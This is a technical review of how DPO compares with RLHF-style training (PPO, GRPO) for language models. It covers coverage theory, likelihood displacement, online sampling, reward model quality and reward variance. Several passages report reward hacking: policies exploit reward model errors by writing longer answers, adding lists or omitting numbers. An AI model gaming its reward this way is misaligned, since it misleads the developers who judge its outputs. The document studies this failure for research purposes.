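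Both proofs give the third answer a reference probability of zero, but a language model gives almost every answer some small probability. Changing the zero to 0.001 and the other two probabilities to 0.4995 doesn't change DPO's loss, and a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time still minimises it. RLHF, however, is no longer guaranteed to avoid the third answer. With β = 0.1 and learned rewards of 1 and 0 for the other two answers, its policy gives the third answer 0.2% of the time if the reward model scores it 1, and 90% of the time if the score is 1.84. The reward model wasn't trained on the third answer either, so RLHF is safe only if the reward model doesn't badly overrate it.

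Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some answers outside the data, but PPO still gave them low probabilities because of the KL penalty.

### Coverage

Song and colleagues analyse the problem in terms of coverage, which is how well the data represent the answers a policy might give. They assume the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. Under global coverage, no possible policy is more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model to give any answer. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

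DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most $2R/\beta$. In both cases, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers.

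For global coverage, $C$ must exceed $10^{510}$, because there are so many possible answers of a hundred tokens that the reference model must give some of them a probability below $10^{-510}$. For RLHF, $C$ is about 500 million when $R = 1$ and β = 0.1. The policy then stays within a KL divergence of 20 from the reference model, but it can still always give an answer that the reference model gives about twice in a billion attempts. RLHF's guarantee is therefore much stronger than DPO's but still too weak to predict how a real model will perform.

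The analysis suggests a way to improve DPO. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on answers that the policy generates during training. It needs no labels for these new answers and no reward model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. So part of the benefit of fresh answers comes from applying the KL penalty to them. HyPO's win rate was still lower than published results for PPO on the same task.

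Online DPO can also improve its own coverage, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). With fixed pairs, the error shrinks slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ pairs, where $C$ again measures how poorly the data cover good answers. If an online learner uses its first batch of labels to improve the policy, the next batch contains more good answers and is therefore more informative. Unlike HyPO, this approach needs a source of labels for the new answers.

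### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

These theorems describe which policies minimise DPO's loss, not which ones training will find. If a policy stored a separate score for each answer, a DPO step on Xu and colleagues' pair would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged, so training would never shift most of the probability to the third answer. But in a neural network, different answers share parameters, so a step on one pair changes the probabilities of many other answers.

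One result is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less likely on average even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied it by training models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the model answered with a single token. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten prompts, taken at the lowest point in training.

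Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a model represents tokens. The model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector stored for that token. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector were a single number that measured agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" would move the state by −1 − (−2) = +1. The score of "Never" would fall by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which would widen the gap between them and lower the loss, but the score of "Yes" would rise by 1.

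For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair from the model's internal states. With $H_c$ and $H_r$ for the sums of these states over the chosen and rejected answers, their score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

A higher score means that the two answers in a pair are more similar and cause more displacement. In one experiment, training Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

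Displacement isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues describe a case with a best, a middle and a worst answer, where the middle answer's features are the average of the other two's. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and the data compare only the middle answer with the worst. Training then moves the policy away from the worst answer and towards the best, which isn't in the data. When the best answer's probability reaches 67%, the middle answer's has fallen to 24%, although it was preferred in every pair. Whether the probability moves to a better or a worse answer depends on how the model relates the answers to one another.

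The similarity of the two answers in each pair may explain why experiments disagree about how common displacement is. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that DPO lowered the probability of chosen answers when they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm but raised it for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They attribute the rise to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's pairs, whose answers often come from models of very different ability.

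Sampling answers from the policy doesn't prevent displacement if all the sampling happens before training. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers such pairs too, and two answers from the same model may well be similar. Sampling repeatedly during training can correct the error, because once "Yes" becomes likely, the policy will generate it and the reward model can give it a low score.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that on a task with a strict output format, offline DPO lost the format when β was low, whereas GRPO kept to it on every test, even at β = 0. GRPO had no KL penalty at β = 0, so the reward kept its answers in format by giving −1 to any that broke it. GRPO also ran without a KL penalty when it beat DPO on GSM8K in Li's experiments. Scoring fresh answers can therefore help even without the penalty. In HyPO, fresh answers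 help through the KL penalty, without being scored.

### Bringing the data closer to the policy

If DPO suffers because its data don't match the policy, a closer match should improve it. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, starting with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers that had little to do with the preference data. They first tried further SFT on the safe answers in SafeRLHF before DPO. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the further-tuned model generated new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and the latest policy became the reference model for the next round.

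| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Further SFT improved DPO's safety by 16.4 points, but it used only safe answers, so some of the gain may come from imitating them rather than from a better match between the model and the preference data. Iterative DPO then closed the rest of the safety gap with PPO within two rounds. The cause of this gain is also uncertain, because iterative DPO replaced both the dataset's answers and its labels, with the new labels coming from the reward model.

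Freshly sampled answers did not improve helpfulness. Iterative DPO scored lower than DPO after further SFT, and more than 7 points lower than PPO from the same starting point. The earlier comparison of DPO models on this dataset showed that the choice of pairs mattered more.

### The same loss with different samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the loss the same to isolate the effect of sampling. It uses IPO, a method related to DPO that has a squared loss. An 11-billion-parameter model, in place of human judges, labelled four datasets: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena, and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Offline IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs. Online IPO trained an identical policy on its own answers, labelled by a preference model of the same size that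 had learned from the same pairs.

Online training did better at almost every KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning can't explain this advantage.

They then saved every pair from the online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. Training in the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled pairs contained the same answers and labels, but training on them was little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. A wider range of answers is therefore not enough on most of these datasets. The policy also has to see the answers at about the time it would write them itself, though a small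 amount of shuffling did no harm.

Tang and colleagues built a dataset from the answers of the final online policy, which had a high win rate, but offline training on it improved the starting SFT model only slightly. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from that SFT model.

The effect depends partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better of two answers, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. SFT only raises the probability of good answers, while IPO and DPO also lower the probability of bad ones, which achieves little if the policy no longer generates them. This may be why the order of the data matters more for IPO.

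The offline policies also ranked the stored pairs more accurately, scoring 60% to 70%, while the online policies scored slightly below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better answers, so a low DPO loss on a fixed dataset is a poor guide to how well the policy will write.

Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh answers matter, using artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length. In one task, the best answers were very short, and the reference model rarely produced them. In another, the best answers had the average length, which the reference model already tended to produce. They varied how old the answers were when PPO trained on them. Fresher answers improved results on the first task but made no significant difference on the second. The benefit was larger when the preference data also differed greatly from the reference model's answers.

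On the tasks with very short answers, online DPO learned faster and ended with a better policy than either offline DPO or PPO. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that directly comparing two answers, as DPO does, gives a stronger and less noisy signal than PPO's scores, but they don't claim that online DPO will always do better. When the best answers were of average length, all the methods did about equally well. If this carries over to real tasks, RLHF should beat offline DPO mainly where good answers are rare at the start of training.

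### How fresh the answers need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model that generates the answers received the policy's latest parameters. In offline DPO it never received them, so all the answers came from the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In semi-online DPO it received them every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, and in online DPO after every step. An automatic check labelled the mathematics answers. Every version used the same reward model to label the answers to open-ended requests.

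The table gives the percentage of problems solved on Math500 and NuminaMath, the AlpacaEval win rate with the older GPT-4 as judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
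| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updates every 100 steps gave the full benefit of fully online training. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly old answers do no harm. It is also practical, because computers can generate a hundred steps' worth of answers in parallel. On open-ended requests, updates every 100 steps made training too unstable, and on Arena-Hard, updates every 10 steps lost more than half of the gain from online training.

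Offline DPO also trained on the starting model's own answers, so the gap between offline and online DPO comes from failing to replace those answers as the policy changes, not from using another model's text. The scores for open-ended requests may overstate the gain from online training, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores and online training made answers longer. AlpacaEval's length correction removes only some of this bias.

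*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (August 2026) is the newest study that separates sampling from the loss, but it doesn't involve a language model. It used DPO to train a model that predicts protein structures, with an external scorer to label the predictions. On one test protein, offline DPO achieved an average score of 0.55 to 0.57 out of 1 with 100, 500 or 1,000 labels. Online DPO did no better with 100 labels but reached 0.708 with 1,000. More labels helped only when they could be used on the model's latest predictions. Li's study is the newest controlled comparison on language models, but it changes the loss and the sampling together. Li attributes the gap of about 9 points between GRPO and offline DPO on GSM8K to online training, but part of it could come from the loss.

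### When stored answers work better

Fresh answers help little if the policy can't yet write good ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either the answers in UltraFeedback or the model's own answers. The same preference model labelled both sets, so only the answers differed. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval after one round of training.

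| Model | Before DPO | UltraFeedback answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama 3, the strongest of the three models at the start, improved more from training on its own answers, while Zephyr improved more from training on UltraFeedback. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own answers. After a first round on UltraFeedback, however, a second round on its own answers raised Zephyr's win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback.

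Sun and colleagues conclude that training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied answers from outside and later benefits from better answers of its own. The boundary between the stages is uncertain with so few models, but the order makes sense because many of UltraFeedback's answers come from models far stronger than Phi-2, and a model learns little from choosing the better of two poor answers.

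This seems to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh answers help most when good answers are rare. But the policy in their tasks could improve in small steps, since it could always write a slightly shorter answer and sample again, while Sun and colleagues' models wrote only one set of answers per round. A weak starting model should also hold back PPO, which learns only from its own answers. That could be why PPO gained nothing over SFT when Xu and colleagues trained the smallest Code Llama on programming problems.

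### How much of the gap comes from sampling

A few experiments include offline DPO, DPO on fresh answers, and PPO or GRPO, so we can roughly estimate how much of the gap between offline DPO and PPO or GRPO closes when DPO uses fresh answers. On HH-RLHF, for example, Xu and colleagues reported reward scores of 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO, so fresh answers closed 63% of the gap (0.067 of 0.107). The SafeRLHF figures below use the models that had further SFT.

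| Task | Comparison | Share of the gap that fresh answers closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Math500) | Lanchantin and colleagues | All |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | Lanchantin and colleagues | All |
| Harder requests (Arena-Hard) | Lanchantin and colleagues | 76% |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | Xu and colleagues | 63% |
| SafeRLHF safety | Xu and colleagues | All |
| SafeRLHF helpfulness | Xu and colleagues | None |

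Lanchantin and colleagues' figures are more reliable because their experiments kept the same source of labels. Xu and colleagues' figures mix the effect of new answers with that of new labels. Still, fresh answers account for at least three quarters of RLHF's lead over DPO on four of the six measures, and for more than half on another.

The size of that lead also varies. GRPO beat offline DPO by 22 points on AlpacaEval, but in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO, which also trained on fresh answers, led offline DPO by only 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning that preference training changes little, whereas AlpacaEval directly measures which answers a judge prefers.

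A gap remains in helpfulness on SafeRLHF and, to a lesser extent, in ordinary dialogue. It is largest in programming, where Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO did worse than SFT. Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO can't always match RLHF, so such a gap is possible in principle, but the programming result may have a simpler cause. On the hardest problems, many of the chosen answers were correct solutions from the dataset, which the policy was very unlikely to generate. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any mathematics problem for which the model produced no correct answer, and their online DPO did as well as GRPO.

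## How the quality of the reward model changes the result

Fresh answers help only if a developer can tell the good ones from the bad. RLHF relies on the reward model for this, so the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes. Under the best policy, an answer's probability grows with $e^{r/\beta}$, so at β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 makes it $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely relative to answers with correct scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it avoids these errors, but its implicit reward has errors of its own.

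### Four reward models, one policy

Ivison and colleagues tested how much a better reward model improves PPO. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mix of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. They first tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They also ran a best-of-16 test, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. They then trained the 13B policy with PPO, using each reward model in turn.

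| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Increasing the size of the UltraFeedback reward model from 13B to 70B parameters raised the policy's GSM8K score by 5 points but its overall average by only 0.6. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. In the best-of-16 test, the reward model that produced the best policy ranked first, but the 13B UltraFeedback model, which produced the second-best policy, ranked last.

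DPO trained on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0, and PPO beat it by 0.6 to 1.8 points with all four reward models. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B as the policy, which method won on truthfulness depended on the reward model. DPO scored 71.4, while PPO scored 69.6 with an 8B reward model and 72.8 with a 70B one. The larger reward model also increased PPO's lead in the overall average from 0.8 to 1.7 points.

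Part of this gain comes from a much larger model, which DPO didn't use. A developer could also use the 70B reward model to label new pairs for iterative DPO, but Ivison and colleagues didn't try this.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, also compares a 72B reward model with a 7B one. Training with the 72B model gave higher Arena-Hard scores after a correction for style, and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Results on code differed by less than 1%. With the 7B model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers.

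### Why a reward model's test score can mislead

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared nine reward models by testing the policies trained with them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined which answers became preference pairs. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena visitors on the resulting models.

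The nine trained policies had ratings between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of them were rated slightly below the original, within the margin of error. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies with lower ratings. Larger reward models did not consistently produce better policies either. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, and the policy trained with the 7B InternLM2 reward model was rated 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20B version.

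This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and among nine models with similar scores, other differences can easily outweigh accuracy. Accuracy at predicting Chatbot Arena votes was the best guide to the final ratings, though most of the training prompts and all of the final votes also came from that website. Frick and colleagues trained the policies with DPO instead of PPO, so their experiment shows that DPO also depends on the quality of the reward model when one supplies its labels.

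In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one good answer out of four in most categories. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The SFT version averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and the version its developers had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

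Malik and colleagues found that PPO performed about as well as DPO with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, and their best PPO run beat DPO. But PPO did much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. It also did worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO. A developer who uses the top reward model from a leaderboard might therefore find that DPO wins, while one who trains a reward model from the policy's own SFT checkpoint might find a tie. The comparison slightly favors PPO because they report its best checkpoint over a range of settings.

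Newer benchmarks try to predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap". It reports that its tests, which are based on individual users' preferences, match best-of-N and PPO results more closely than earlier benchmarks do. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The share of correct verdicts, between 73% and 76% for most of these models, had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a measure that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may fail once the policy's answers start to change.

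### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ that the policy writes to the same prompt, it is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))^2\big]$$

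Suppose the policy is equally likely to write the polite and the rude reply to the professor. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them correctly, but the variance of the scores is only 0.0001. Each score is 0.01 from the average, so training changes the policy only slightly. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and each score is 0.4 from the average, which makes the training signal 40 times as strong.

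Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting variance averaged over the training prompts. In the example, the smaller variance makes this minimum time about 12 times as long, if all else is equal. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can improve it quickly if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

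To test this, they trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback answers. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking but squeezed the scores together. The table shows three of the five mixtures, with all the rewards scaled to make their variances comparable.

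| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but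 to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and could fall.

Low variance might also explain why PPO lost to DPO in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment, even when PPO trained on the true classifier's scores. No one seems to have published a measurement of the variance in those runs.

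Iterative DPO doesn't have this weakness, because it uses only the order of the scores. The squeezed reward would give it perfect labels. PPO and iterative DPO may therefore need different reward models, and a comparison that gives both the same one could favour either.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and no reward model produced the largest gain in true reward for every policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it raised their scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

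### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

A DPO policy's implicit reward can also score new answers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared it with an explicit reward model, the separate model used in RLHF, on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On data like the training set, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

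The difference also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, using each kind of reward to label the new answers. Ordinary DPO had already raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the problem to how each reward depends on individual words. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal state $h$ at the end of the answer, which largely reflects the answer's meaning. If training changes only the final layer, a step on one pair changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

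$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the states for the chosen and rejected answers. A paraphrase of the chosen answer usually has a similar state, so its score rises too.

DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for individual tokens. Training makes the exact tokens of the chosen answer more likely, which leaves less probability for other tokens in the same positions. If the chosen answer starts with "Certainly", an equally good answer that starts with "Gladly" can therefore lose reward. Likelihood displacement involves a similar effect.

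In a simple test, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models stayed 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the ranking of nearly all the paraphrased pairs.

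Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward on real datasets, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy of each kind of reward. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations for UltraFeedback, and a set of mathematics answers written differently for RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
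| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse on new wording but better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. The theory doesn't explain the second result. Lin and colleagues found the explicit model ahead on almost all unfamiliar data, but they tested chat, question answering and summaries, not mathematics or code. The explicit model's advantage therefore seems well supported for familiar kinds of tasks with new wording, but not for new subjects.

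These results also bear on Swamy and colleagues' argument that RLHF wins because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit one 98.0%, yet the implicit reward's policy could not produce a single correct route. The implicit reward scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it, so it can recognise a correct answer that its policy is still extremely unlikely to produce.

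Razin and colleagues show that the difficulty of producing answers doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward. They accept that it may still explain differences between trained policies.

### When the score rises and quality falls

As training for higher scores moves the policy away from the reward model's training data, the policy can produce answers that the reward model overrates. This is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking, when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. In simulations by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, training against a learned reward eventually lowered the true reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites these simulations and reports the same pattern with reward models trained on human preferences.

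DPO can overoptimise too, although it has no separate score for developers to watch rise. Its loss keeps falling as the policy widens the margin on a pair, even if other judges would disagree with the label. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes IPO as a response to this kind of overfitting. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO and IPO deteriorate at high KL divergences in much the same way as RLHF, often before finishing one pass through the data.

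An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, should help if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each language model. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

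Averaging the scores of five reward models gave better results than using one. In best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the SFT model's in 85.3% of comparisons on average. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models from the same pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble from five different runs. In RLHF, overoptimisation was also least common with ensembles from different runs, but pretraining five models takes a lot of compute.

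Ensembles didn't help when all the reward models shared a mistake, because averaging can't correct an error that every member makes. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length on the Reddit task. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

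The choice of benchmark can hide overoptimisation. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO training for longer, AlpacaEval scores rose, but scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. A comparison that used only AlpacaEval could therefore favour an overoptimised PPO policy. Developers also try to correct known biases directly. For example, the training method in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adjusts rewards for length and adds a bonus for concise answers that are good enough.

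### Automatic tests instead of a reward model

In programming and mathematics, a verifiable reward can avoid many of these errors. Frick and colleagues measured how often the nine reward models in their experiment preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their accuracy ranged from 44% to 74% on programming problems, where three of the nine scored 52% or less, about as good as guessing. On competition mathematics, it ranged from 63% to 79%. Newer models do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% in the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%.

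A policy can't learn to write correct programs from near-random scores, but running the programs against thorough tests gives it a reliable signal. This may be one reason PPO's largest wins over DPO came on programming problems with automatic tests. Those experiments also used different data and tuning from the ones with learned rewards, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the tests.

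A verifiable reward doesn't necessarily favour reinforcement learning over DPO, because online DPO can use the same tests to label its pairs. It did this when it matched GRPO in mathematics. Offline DPO benefits less because it can apply the tests only to answers collected before training.

Reward variance matters even when the reward is perfectly accurate. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a group of 16 answers has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer. When this happens, GRPO learns nothing from the reward, and online DPO can't form a pair of a correct and an incorrect answer.

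A high verifiable reward during training also doesn't guarantee good results on other problems. *CircuitLens* (2026) compares ways of choosing training problems and reports a correlation of −0.18 between the training reward and accuracy on later tests. The set of problems with the lowest training reward, 0.265, led to the highest GSM8K score, 85.8%. A policy will naturally earn less reward on harder problems, so this isn't evidence of overoptimisation. But it means a developer can't choose between training runs by their reward alone.

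Results with automatic tests don't carry over to tasks judged by taste, such as deciding which of two letters is kinder or which summary reads better. No program can check these judgments, and people often disagree about them. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model's accuracy at predicting human votes was a better guide to its policy's rating than its accuracy at recognising correct answers. The 7B InternLM2 reward model was the least accurate of the nine on programming problems, at 44%, yet it produced the policy with the third-highest rating.

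RLHF still needs a learned reward model for tasks judged by human preference, such as writing a kind letter, with the risks that brings. PPO's success on programming tests is therefore weak evidence that it would beat DPO on these tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a 235-billion-parameter reward model for the human-preference stage of its training, which compares two answers and writes out its reasoning before scoring them.

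## How tuning and implementation change the ranking

Even with an accurate reward, the details of training can decide which method wins. Xu and colleagues got PPO to beat iterative DPO on introductory APPS problems, 44.4% to 34.2% with Code Llama 34B, only after they made three changes to the training procedure. With the same model, problems and tests, a plain version of PPO solved 18.0%, about 16 points less than iterative DPO and well below the SFT model's 38.6%.

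### The settings each method needs

Researchers have to choose many settings before training starts. Xu and colleagues give twelve numerical settings for PPO and four for DPO: β, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the data). The table shows the main settings and what tends to go wrong when each is too high or too low.

| Setting | Method | Too low | Too high |
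|---|---|---|---|
| β (the KL coefficient in PPO) | Both | The policy drifts far from the reference model and its answers can degenerate | The policy stays near the reference model and improves little |
| Learning rate | Both | Training ends before the policy has changed much | Updates overshoot, and the policy can end up worse than the SFT model |
| Epochs | Both | The policy learns only part of what the data could teach it | DPO overfits its stored pairs, and PPO exploits errors in the reward model |
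| Batch size | Both, but mainly PPO | Each update depends on a few lucky or unlucky answers | The policy gets fewer updates from the same number of answers |
| Value model's learning rate | PPO | Predictions lag behind the policy, so the advantages are wrong | Predictions swing from batch to batch, so the advantages are noisy |
| Sampling temperature | PPO | Answers to a prompt are nearly identical, so their scores teach little | Many answers are poor and unlike those the policy will give in use |

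PPO also involves yes-or-no choices, such as whether to normalise the advantages and whether to keep the reference model fixed.

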